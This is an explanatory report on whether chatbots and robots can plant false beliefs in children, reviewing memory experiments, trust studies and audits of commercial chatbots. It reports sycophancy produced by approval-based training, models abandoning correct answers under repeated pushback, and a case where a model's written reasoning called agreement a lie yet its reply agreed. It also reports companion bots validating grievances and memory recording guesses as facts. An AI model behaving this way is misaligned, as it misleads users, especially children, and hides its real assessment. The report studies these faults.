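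Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) describes one experiment from this work. Children watched a slideshow of a crime and then recalled the details for a human or a robot, both of which slipped false information into the conversation. The robot was less likely to mislead them. Buchanan makes the stronger claim that the robot's false information did not impair the children's memory at all. This may mean only that the researchers detected no effect, and small experiments often miss real effects.

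Neither account gives the number of children. *Moving Toward an Intelligent Interactive Social Engagement Framework for Information Gathering* (Bethel, Henkel and colleagues, 2017) mentions 186 children aged 8 to 12 across all the project's studies to that date, but some of those studies were about bullying, not memory. The team submitted a full report to a journal in April 2018. Bethel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) still listed it as needing revisions, and it does not seem to have appeared since. The result deserves some weight because it is the only one of its kind, but nobody outside the team can check it.

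It is also unclear why the robot did so little harm. The children may not have regarded it as a person whose opinion mattered. But Deborah Eakin, the memory researcher on the team, told The Commercial Dispatch (*Meet Nao*, 2016) that children might think of the robot as they would a person, though the college students had not seemed to. That was an early impression from interviews about bullying. If she was right, the likelier explanation is that the robot gave children less encouragement than the human interviewer did. A chatbot may give at least as much encouragement as a person.

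Work with older children also suggests that an interviewer's artificial appearance does little to protect them from false suggestions. *Avatars in child investigative interviews*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Abertay University in Scotland, describes two experiments in which adolescents watched a video of a mock crime and then answered questions from a person or an avatar. Their suggestibility to false information did not differ significantly between the two, even when the avatar was a faceless abstract shape. But a person controlled every avatar, so the experiments tested only the effect of the interviewer's appearance.

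*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* is the nearest study with a chatbot. It compared a language model with untrained adults in interviews with children about a staged event the children had witnessed, to see which asked better questions and drew out more correct information. The researchers did not set out to plant false details.

### Why researchers have not tried it with a chatbot

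Researchers cannot safely assume that explaining a deception after an experiment, as they usually do with adults, will undo its effects on children. Hritz and Ceci review evidence that children can keep to a false memory in later neutral interviews, and that correcting an interviewer's false suggestion often fails to undo it. Warning children that questions may be tricky reduced their errors on suggestive questions by only about 5%. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* cites studies in which children's reports still showed signs of distortion up to a year after they had met false information. Researchers therefore cannot promise parents that an experiment will leave their child's memories unchanged.

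Experiments with generative chatbots are harder to review for ethics because nobody can read the chatbot's half of the conversation in advance. An ethics committee could approve every word that the Sam Stone interviewers said, but Chan's chatbot added details that the researchers had not written. Adults can shrug off an invented detail about a robbery more easily than a six-year-old can an invented remark about a classmate.

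These obstacles make the experiment hard to run, but not impossible. Ethics committees have approved studies in which people misled children about a torn book or a science show, and a chatbot limited to trivial details and pre-written replies would pose much the same risk. Chatbots that can hold a conversation with a young child are also recent, and research takes time, which may explain part of the gap.

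### Which questions children take to a machine

In September 2026, Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in which children chose between asking a parent and asking a chatbot. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Thirty-five six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each had 21 questions to ask. For each question, they could ask their parent, by phone in another room, or ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet, and only the one they chose answered.

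There were seven questions about facts, seven about the child's own life and seven about other people. The researchers scored each set from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). The score seems to be the number of times the child chose the AI minus the number of times she chose the parent. A score of 2.23 would then mean that she chose the AI on about 4.6 questions, or (7 + 2.23) / 2, and the parent on about 2.4.

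| Subject | Example | Questions out of 7 put to the AI, age six | Questions out of 7 put to the AI, age eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far it is to the moon | 4.6 (score 2.23) | 4.5 (score 2.09) |
| Other people | What it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing | 4.9 (score 2.74) | 4.9 (score 2.83) |
| The child's own life | The child's first word as a baby | 2.2 (score −2.60) | 1.4 (score −4.26) |

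Converted in this way, the preference for the AI looks moderate. Children still chose parents for about a third of the questions about facts and other people. Their preference for parents on questions about their own lives was stronger, especially at age eight, when they chose the parent for four out of five of those questions.

The surprising result concerned questions about other people. Astor and colleagues had predicted that children would prefer the AI for facts and their parents for personal matters, but they made no prediction here, since children might have thought that only a person could explain feelings. Children took these questions to the AI slightly more often than questions about the moon, though the difference was not statistically significant.

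So children defer to a chatbot least about what has happened to them, which is the subject of most false-memory research. One child told the researchers, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A child who thinks this way has good reason to doubt a chatbot that tells her Leo took her hat, because the chatbot was not on the bus.

This is only partly reassuring. The example in the table concerns the child's infancy, which a parent witnessed and the child cannot remember. But the parent, like the chatbot, did not witness the bus ride. The experiment also set the chatbot against another person rather than against the child's own memory, which is what suggestion competes with. A girl who would never ask a chatbot what happened to her hat may still be open to its answer if it offers one.

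Children may also tell a machine things about their lives that they would not ask it about. According to Mother Jones, Bethel noticed in an earlier experiment that preschoolers revealed secrets to robots as often as to people, sometimes with less prompting. In a later experiment, more than half of the children said they could confide in the robot in a way they could not with a human. If a child tells a chatbot about a bad day, it can ask a leading question based on what she said, even if she doesn't treat it as an authority on her life.

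Children's readiness to ask about other people is more worrying. A chatbot that has never met Leo can only guess at the answer to "Why does Leo keep looking at me?" If it guesses that he is up to something, that can affect what the child later believes about him. In the Sam Stone study, suggestive questions produced more accusations from children who had already been told that Stone was clumsy than from children who had not. A chatbot could both give a child a bad impression of someone and later ask leading questions about that person.

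Astor's experiment did not test that sequence, and the researchers made it less likely by instructing the AI to ask no follow-up questions. The experiment also favoured the AI in one respect, because each child chatted with it for about five minutes beforehand but had no equivalent warm-up with the parent. Some children may have chosen the AI for its novelty. All the children came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them to explain their choices.

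### Asking a machine and believing it

A child's choice of whom to ask does not necessarily show whom the child believes. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) offered 30 children aged five and six the chance to learn about obscure animals from a person or from an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant. The children preferred to learn from the Echo, perhaps because they found it more fun, but did not trust it more than the person. A study of 30 children could have missed a modest difference in trust, but the result is still a reason not to treat Astor's scores as a measure of belief.

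Other evidence suggests that the division between facts and personal matters does extend to trust. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight heard a voice assistant and a human answer several kinds of questions. The older the children were, the more they trusted the assistant on facts and the human on personal information. The human was not the child's parent, so loyalty to a parent cannot fully explain why children take personal questions to people.

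The older children in Astor's study were more impressed by the AI than the younger ones, and also more aware that it could be wrong. When the researchers asked who knew most about things, 51% of all the children said the AI, 26% said both equally and 23% said their parents. Only one eight-year-old chose their parents, so nearly all the children who did were six. Yet 94% of the eight-year-olds said the AI could make mistakes, compared with 82% of all the children, so the figure for six-year-olds must have been about 70%.

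Knowing that a machine can make mistakes probably does little to protect a child, for the same reason that general warnings do little to protect adults. One six-year-old said of the AI's mistakes, "Yes, he just lied," which suggests that some children also attribute errors to motives. A child who expects falsehoods to come from bad intentions might be slow to suspect a chatbot that is always kind to her, although no study has tested this.

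### Trust that depends on past mistakes

Selective trust is a child's choice of whom to believe, based on signs such as past accuracy or expertise. Psychologists usually study it by having a child watch someone name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The same person then names an object the child has never seen, and the psychologists record whether the child accepts the name. The method works equally well with a robot.

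Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes an experiment in which each child met either the robot NAO or a woman who copied its movements. The children accepted new information from a robot or human informant who had been accurate before, but not from one who might be unreliable. An experimenter beside the child asked the questions, so that the child would not feel pressed to agree with the informant. This makes compliance a less likely explanation for their answers than it is in most suggestibility research. One of the researchers said in *Who do children trust more, robots or humans?* that children may rely more on signs of reliability as they get older.

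*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which three- to six-year-olds received conflicting information from a robot and a person, and more often trusted the robot. Children may therefore not believe a parent over a chatbot just because the parent is human. But the study did not include the children's own parents, whom they have much more reason to believe.

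Selective trust should protect children from machines that make obvious mistakes, but much less from machines that agree with them. A child can spot an informant's errors only by comparing what it says with what she already believes. If she thinks that whales are fish and the chatbot agrees, its answer looks correct to her. The more readily it agrees with her, the more accurate it seems, and the more she may trust it when it brings up something she knows nothing about. This is an inference from how selective trust works, and no experiment has yet compared children's trust in an agreeable chatbot with their trust in one that corrects them.

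*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (2024), by Evan Orticio and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, offers indirect support. The researchers showed four- to seven-year-olds a series of claims about animals, some true and some plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The children then had to judge a new claim, that all members of an alien species had three eyes. The aliens wore dark glasses, and the children could check as many aliens as they liked before deciding. Children who had seen more false claims checked more aliens.

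The claims came from an electronic book or a simple search engine, not a chatbot, but the finding probably carries over. Children became careful after seeing errors they could recognise. A chatbot that occasionally makes an obvious mistake about zebras may put a child on her guard, but one that is accurate about animals and agrees with everything she says about school gives her no such cue. Children in this experiment could also check the claims easily by looking behind the glasses, whereas a child has no comparable way to check what a chatbot says about a classmate's motives.

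### When a machine contradicts a child

The studies of trust mostly concern things that children do not know, but *Children conform, adults resist*, by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018), tested children on questions whose answers they could see. Forty-three children aged seven to nine had to say which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, they answered 87% of the questions correctly. When three small robots sat with them and gave unanimous wrong answers, the children got 75% right. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'. Adults who did the same task went along with a group of people but resisted the robots.

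The children answered in front of the robots, so the figures do not show whether any of them came to see the lines differently. Compliance is the more likely explanation because the task was so easy, as it was in the similar experiment with human adults. Three-quarters of the answers were still correct. The study is important because it shows that machines can put children under enough social pressure to change their answers, which the robot interviewer at Mississippi State apparently did not. But a group of robots that all say the same thing exerts more pressure than a single robot, and a child normally talks to one chatbot at a time.

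In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school pupils in Sweden work through a three-part geometry problem with a single robot, Furhat, which has an animated face. The pupils knew this kind of problem from class. In the last part, the robot proposed a wrong solution after each pupil had produced evidence that pointed to the correct one. If the pupil disagreed, the robot argued for its solution.

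Three pupils accepted the robot's wrong solution at once, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out. So 14 of the 22 ended up agreeing with the robot, although with so few pupils the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The study did not compare the robot with a human partner, so it cannot show whether a robot persuades better or worse than a classmate would.

The pupils seem to have been persuaded, not just polite. González-Oliveras and colleagues report that during the debate the pupils' uncertainty and their trust in the robot's information appeared to rise together until they agreed with it. The robot did not flatter anyone, but it spoke in a neutral tone and showed no doubt, which the researchers suspect made its mistaken arguments seem more objective. A chatbot that never praises a child could still persuade her of something false if it sounded sure and gave a plausible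 reason.

In the same study, 19 of the 22 pupils objected when they first heard the wrong answer, and 11 of those 19 changed their minds only because the robot kept arguing. A sycophantic chatbot would probably have given way at the first objection, and on these figures it would have misled only the three pupils who did not object, instead of 14.

These pupils were adolescents, and the robot used prepared material instead of a language model. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that pupils who use conversational AI more often may resist less. Chan's mixed results on experience with AI do not clearly support this.

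### Children who test the machine

*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 children aged seven to nine in a two-week workshop at five American elementary schools. Each child brought a familiar toy and used a program called ToyTalk to create a version of it that could converse. The child chose the toy's purpose, personality and rules, then talked to it by voice or text. A language model wrote the toy's replies.

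The children spent much of their time testing the toy's knowledge and how it described itself. Nineteen of 68 children gave it a false premise to see how it would respond. A child might, for example, tell a toy cat that it lives under the sea and see whether it agrees. This is a good test for sycophancy because the child knows the right answer and can tell when the toy agrees with something false. With a toy, however, agreement may look like joining in a game, and some of the 19 may have been playing.

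Xiao and colleagues found seven episodes in which the toy and a child disagreed about a fact, and the child corrected the toy every time. This is encouraging, since the children were about the age of the girl with the lost hat and could evidently contradict a talking machine without much trouble. But seven episodes are very few, and even if children let a third of such errors pass, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing seven corrections in a row.

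The more serious limitation is that Xiao and colleagues studied only mismatches that were visible in the records. A child who believed a false statement would probably have carried on talking, leaving no sign of disagreement. The seven episodes therefore show what children did once they had noticed an error, but provide little evidence of how many errors they missed.

The workshop was also designed to make children notice errors. ToyTalk let instructors plant factual mistakes in some of the toy's replies so that the class could learn to examine what an AI told them. Children in such a lesson have a reason to be suspicious and an adult nearby who approves of catching the toy's mistakes, unlike a child alone in her bedroom. Each child in the workshop had also decided what her own toy should be like, so she knew better than the program on many subjects.

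Few of the children changed the toy's settings after a mismatch. They mostly corrected it in conversation, kept going or tested it again. Correcting it in conversation is how a child would correct a friend, but it works only if the machine retains the correction. If a child tells a chatbot "no, I left it on the bus" and the chatbot accepts this but says again the next day that it was stolen, she would have to repeat the correction each time.

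## Tests of chatbots in use and surveys of the children who use them

Most of the chatbots and robots in these experiments followed researchers' instructions, and some were instructed to mislead. Children at home talk to commercial products that nobody has told to deceive them. Researchers can test these products by sending them messages and scoring the replies. Such tests have taught them much more about agreement than about leading questions, because the AI industry recognises sycophancy as a fault and has ways to measure it.

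### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent, but companies have to train it further before it behaves like an assistant. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes one common method, in which people compare replies to the same message and choose the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second system, usually called a reward model, to score any reply. Further training then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

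The bias towards agreement comes from the people's choices. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, analysed this kind of data and found that people were more likely to favour a reply that matched the user's stated views. Both the people and the systems trained to predict their choices sometimes ranked a convincing, agreeable reply above a correct one. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot, because someone comparing two replies on an unfamiliar subject may not know which is correct but can easily tell which is more pleasant.

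Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical model, each reply has a score r, and the scores fit people's choices according to the formula

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The training favours high-scoring replies, but a penalty of strength β discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the training strikes the best possible balance between the two, then

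new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If people choose an agreeable reply over an equally good but blunter one 60% of the time, the odds favor the agreeable reply by 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training is messier, and companies can add other signals that reward accuracy, but a slight preference for agreement among the people who compare replies can have a large effect.

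OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Users had reported that the model kept complimenting them extravagantly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it "glazes too much", according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believed that several changes had together weakened a reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company said can favour agreeable replies.

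### How often chatbots take the user's side

The most cited measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers sent three sets of messages to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first set contained general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had blamed the writer. The third described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among the replies that clearly took a position, the researchers counted how many approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

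| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Quarrels in which the forum had blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts | No comparison | 47% |

The 87% figure is an interpretation. Cheng and colleagues call the models' rate on the advice requests 48% higher than the human rate, but they also describe the 48 as the difference from a human baseline of 39%, so they seem to mean percentage points. A relative increase of 48% would put the models' rate at only about 58%.

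The higher figure, 87%, describes less than a third of the replies, because a typical model took a clear position in only 885 of its replies to the 3,027 advice requests. It therefore does not mean that chatbots approve of nearly everything. The zero in the table results from how the researchers chose the posts. The human advice used for comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to a preliminary version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A friend or grandmother might take a child's side more often than a columnist would.

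The models rarely said outright that users were right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A chatbot can even approve of a user by disagreeing with her. If she says "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts her but tells her what she would like to hear. The girl on the bus might say that losing the hat was her own fault. A chatbot that told her it wasn't would comfort her, but could also leave her looking for someone else to blame.

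Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

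In another of the experiments, warm, human-like replies changed people's judgements no more than neutral ones did. In a third, the advice influenced people equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. This fits poorly with the idea that machines are less persuasive because people feel less social pressure from them, though these participants read a single written reply and did not talk to a robot. People also judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

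These experiments come closest to measuring belief among the tests of ordinary chatbot behaviour described here. However, they concern blame rather than memories of what happened. The participants were 38 years old on average. The sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations had been modified, but it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial products did.

According to the preliminary version, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. A chatbot could therefore harm a child's view of Leo without saying anything false about him, by never asking whether he might have picked up the hat to give it back. The participants also rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted them more. If adults who give feedback in everyday use share these preferences, their ratings will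 push the next round of training toward sycophancy.

### Giving way to a user who insists

A chatbot's factual answers are easier to score than its approval of a user's conduct, because people disagree about what good advice is. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a correct answer when a user keeps contradicting it. The researchers, from Texas A&M University and the University of Cincinnati, had a language model play a user who is friendly, confident and wrong. This simulated user read each reply, chose one of 24 ways to argue back, and wrote a single colloquial sentence. The conversation ended when the chatbot gave in or after 25 turns.

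Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. The researchers counted a chatbot as giving in only if it stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often four commercial models did so.

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
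|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include questions that the model never answered correctly, which made up between 2% and 8% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who labelled 100 replies without seeing Claude's verdicts agreed with 88 of them, so the broad pattern is probably right, but small differences between Claude and the other models may not be reliable.

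Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because companies specifically train them not to endorse prejudice, but give them no comparable training in defending facts. Chatbots are likely to resist an accusation against a classmate even less, because it isn't a stereotype about a group and they have no knowledge of their own with which to dispute it.

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 83% of the cases where Gemini or DeepSeek accepted a false fact, that reasoning still contained the correct one, so better knowledge alone would not prevent such failures. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

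Appeals to emotion weakened the chatbot's position in 44% of the turns in which the simulated user tried them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments. The simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have appealed to emotion when the chatbot's position was already weakening. But Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training models to be warm made them more likely to endorse false beliefs, particularly when users expressed feelings. A child who is upset about her hat makes an emotional appeal without meaning to, and makers of chatbots for children have good reason to make them warm.

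The high bar for counting a reply as giving in probably excludes some harmful replies. One chatbot never endorsed a stereotype about the people of a certain country but advised a traveller to act as if everyone there meant them harm. The researchers recorded such advice separately and did not count it as giving in. Similarly, a chatbot that told the girl to keep her things away from Leo would be treating him as a thief without claiming that he took anything.

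Few children would argue for 25 turns or change tactics as skilfully as the simulated user. When Tang and colleagues replaced that user with four fixed follow-up messages, DeepSeek accepted only 20% of the false facts by turn 5, compared with 50% before the change. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how it would respond to stubborn seven-year-olds, who tend to repeat themselves.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. These lower rates may conflict less with the results of Tang and colleagues than they appear to, because Hedrih measured shares of responses while Tang and colleagues counted conversations. If every response carried an independent 12.3% risk, about 96% of 25-turn conversations would contain at least one false affirmation.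 At 0.08%, only 2% would. This is a rough calculation, since responses in the same conversation are not independent. Hedrih also reports that some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim, which could leave a child remembering whichever answer she preferred.

The newest models may be harder to sway. For TWiT, the presenter Mikah Sargent told GPT-6 three times that Canberra was not the capital of Australia and three times that 51 was a prime number, and it disagreed each time. It was less consistent on a matter of judgement, an invented quarrel in which Alex cancelled on Jordan an hour before a birthday dinner. GPT-6 blamed Alex whichever friend Sargent claimed to be, but after Sargent, as Alex, had objected twice, it blamed him "only slightly", although he had given it no new facts about the dinner.

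*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report did not publish results for each model. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three backed down. So parents can't assume that a chatbot will stick to the truth, but the older, harsher results may not apply to every product on sale.

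A chatbot that never gave way would be a poor remedy for constant agreement. If the girl says "no, I left it on the bus", the chatbot ought to believe her over its own guess. Some tests of sycophancy do not allow for this. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 replies that an earlier benchmark's method marked as sycophantic and found that nine were valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives a related warning in its title. The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test was always wrong, which avoided miscounting but means the results can't show whether a model yields when it should.

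### Longer conversations and stored memories

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined conversations in which users looked for support rather than trying to change the chatbot's answer, as Tang and colleagues' simulated user did. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes 180 conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Analysts played users who ranged from curious to ready to act, and scored all 1,800 responses for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

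The average score for the nine mainstream products rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. A score of 2 means the chatbot engages with the topic, perhaps with some sympathy, but does not endorse harmful beliefs. The typical conversation therefore became less protective, but not dangerous. About one in 30 responses from these products was high-risk. The tenth chatbot, Arya, belongs to a fringe platform popular with the far right, and 162 of its 180 responses were high-risk.

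The analysts may have caused part of the rise. After two standard opening messages, they could write their own, and they had instructions to press harder wherever a chatbot accepted a harmful premise or reasoned inconsistently, so later messages were often more demanding than earlier ones. But the analysts sent at most ten messages per conversation, and a child may send a chatbot more than that in an afternoon.

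Dukić and colleagues also found that a chatbot usually kept to its initial style of response, so one that started by accepting a grievance seldom went on to question it. Products sold as companions gave riskier responses than general assistants because they more often offered emotional support or agreement without challenging the user. The researchers had set up each companion as a loyal, non-judgemental and "edgy" friend, which probably made this more likely, but users can choose similar personalities. The study had no child users, and a child's complaint about a classmate is very different from extremist hatred. The results still matter for children because in both cases the user arrives with a grievance and someone to blame.

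Some chatbots also store details about their users between conversations. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which this kind of personalisation made chatbots more likely to agree with users or mirror their views during long conversations. A worse possibility for a child is that the chatbot stores her guess as a fact. If she says that Leo might have taken her hat, the chatbot could record that he took it instead of recording that she suspects him.

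*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers inspect what an assistant has stored after a first chat, then ask it neutral questions that do not call for agreement. Among other things, they score how far each answer presents the user's claim as fact. An answer fails if it blurs who made the claim, and the worst answers drop the attribution or invent evidence. This resembles the source confusion in the Sam Stone and Mr. Science studies, except that the error is in the chatbot's stored notes. The child might hear her own suspicion from the chatbot a week later and take it for independent confirmation.

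### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

Children often ask questions that contain a mistake. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how voice assistants handle such questions from users of any age. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) put 20 false claims about health, politics and world news to ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, each in three ways. In the neutral prompt, they asked whether the claim was true. In the leading prompt, they asked how or why it had happened, as if the claim were true. In the malicious prompt, they asked for a radio-style script presenting it as fact.

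Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of its 60 answers, ChatGPT Voice in 13, and Alexa+ in none. Most of the failures came from the 20 malicious prompts, on which one of the two failing assistants repeated the falsehood 45% of the time and the other 50%. (The published text is inconsistent about which was which.) That is nine or ten failures each, so each must have failed only three to five times on the 40 neutral and leading prompts together. Even if all of those failures came from leading prompts, neither assistant would have accepted more than a quarter of the false premises.

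This result is fairly reassuring for children who ask innocent questions about the news. Amazon attributed Alexa+'s perfect score partly to its partnerships with news organisations. The result is less relevant to a question such as "Why did Leo take my hat?", which has the same form as a leading prompt but is about something no newspaper has reported. An assistant can reject a false premise only if it has a source that contradicts the premise, or if it can detect that it has no evidence and state this in its answer. The test did not examine whether assistants can detect and state that they have no evidence.

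### Tests with children's accounts and simulated children

All of the tests so far used messages from adults or from models playing adults. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union platform, summarises tests in which researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 43% of responses harmful with an older model and 53% after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. These results concern dangerous advice more than false belief, but the researchers also found that ChatGPT tried to keep the conversation going with a follow-up prompt in 99% of responses with GPT-5, compared with 9% with the older model.

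The 99% figure covers follow-up prompts of every kind, not just leading questions. Some prompts are open questions or offers of help, such as "Would you like some ideas for tomorrow?", which don't plant a false detail. "Do you want help telling your teacher what Leo did?" does plant one, because it assumes the theft happened. The figure therefore shows only how often a chatbot has an opportunity to ask a leading question. A chatbot that ends nearly every message with a prompt will ask a child dozens of questions in a long conversation, so even a small share of leading ones would add up. To find that share, researchers would have to classify each question by what the child had already said, as forensic interviewers do. None of the tests described here did this, and those that measured agreement scored only how a chatbot responded to a user's claims.

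A simulated child could make such a count practical. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a language model to play a child aged 7 to 11 in a set of safety scenarios. The model wrote one to three simple sentences at a time, and could sound worried, embarrassed or influenced by friends as the situation required. The researchers gave it a goal for each conversation and told it to respond to whatever the chatbot said. In the same way, a simulated girl with a lost hat could mention that she sits beside Leo, and researchers could count how many chatbots introduced the idea of a theft.

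This approach can only measure the chatbot's behavior. The simulated girl has no memory of a bus ride for a suggestion to distort. If she replied "yes, he grabbed it", that would show the language model's prediction of how a child would talk, not how many real children would say the same.

Chatbots also differ in ways that an average hides. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?* describes how researchers compared several chatbots' answers to emotionally vulnerable questions from children. Some behaved like tools, while others acted as emotionally immersive companions, which the researchers thought might carry more risk. This agrees with what Dukić and colleagues found for adults. A child who moves from a homework assistant to a companion app may therefore face a different level of risk, even if she asks both the same thing.

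### What surveys can add

Almost a third of American teenagers say they have used AI for "serious conversations" instead of talking to other people, according to Stanford. A chatbot's agreement could matter in such conversations, and the chatbot usually has only the teenager's side of the story, as it did in the Reddit quarrels. Younger children may come across chatbots without looking for them. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025), a British report on children's use of chatbots, notes that generative AI is now in the search engines, games and social media that children use every day.

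Heavy use of chatbots and trust in them are not evidence that children hold false beliefs. Audits record a chatbot's words exactly, but they don't involve children, so they can't show whether a child would believe those words.

Surveys that ask children whether a chatbot has misled them will miss any falsehood the children believed, just as the ToyTalk records would have. If a chatbot tells ten children something untrue and three of them see through it, a survey will find three cases of misinformation. If the chatbot becomes more persuasive and only one child sees through it, the survey will find one case, which will look like an improvement.

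A US survey in the *Journal of Adolescence* asked 3,466 teenagers about harmful behaviour by chatbots. In a random sample of that size, chance alone would rarely shift a percentage by more than about two points, but the answers would still cover only behaviour the teenagers had recognised as harmful and were willing to mention. Constant agreement is especially likely to go unreported, since even the adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook it for objectivity.

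Surveys also tend to leave out the youngest users. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children in 2026, and the youngest were ten. Preschoolers, who are usually the most suggestible, can talk to a voice assistant before they can fill in a questionnaire. Researchers mostly have to ask the children's parents, who may not have heard the conversations.

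## Trials of interview methods that avoid leading the child

Interviewers who know that leading questions are harmful still ask them. After the day-care cases, experts agreed on how to question children, yet studies in six countries found that investigators still seldom used open prompts. Many of these investigators had trained extensively and believed they were following the advice. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) therefore turned the advice into a structured script, the NICHD protocol. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) describes the protocol's stages and reviews its early trials.

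### How the protocol works

The table follows an interview from beginning to end, with invented wording for the girl who lost her hat.

| Stage | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Explains the child's task and the ground rules | "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'. If I get something wrong, correct me." |
| Rapport | Puts the child at ease with neutral topics | "Tell me about things you like to do." |
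| Practice | Asks for a detailed account of a recent neutral event | "Tell me everything about your birthday." |
| Finding the subject | Lets the child raise the event, and uses more specific prompts only if she doesn't | "Tell me why you came to talk to me." |
| Open prompts | Asks for the whole story, then for more about things the child has mentioned | "You said you sat next to Leo. Tell me more about that." |
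| Directive questions | Asks for particular facts about things the child has mentioned | "Where was the hat when you sat down?" |
| Option-posing questions | Asks about essential points that are still missing, then returns to open prompts | "Did you have the hat when you got off the bus?" |

The opening stages prepare the child for an unusual kind of conversation. Lamb and Brown (2006) point out in *Conversational apprentices* that adults mostly ask children questions to test what they have learned. A child may therefore assume that the interviewer already knows what happened, and leave things out or try to guess the preferred answer. Children will even try to answer questions that make no sense, especially yes/no questions. The ground rules tell the child that she is the expert and that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The practice stage shows her how much detail the interviewer wants,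 because young children usually answer "What did you do today?" with something like "I played."

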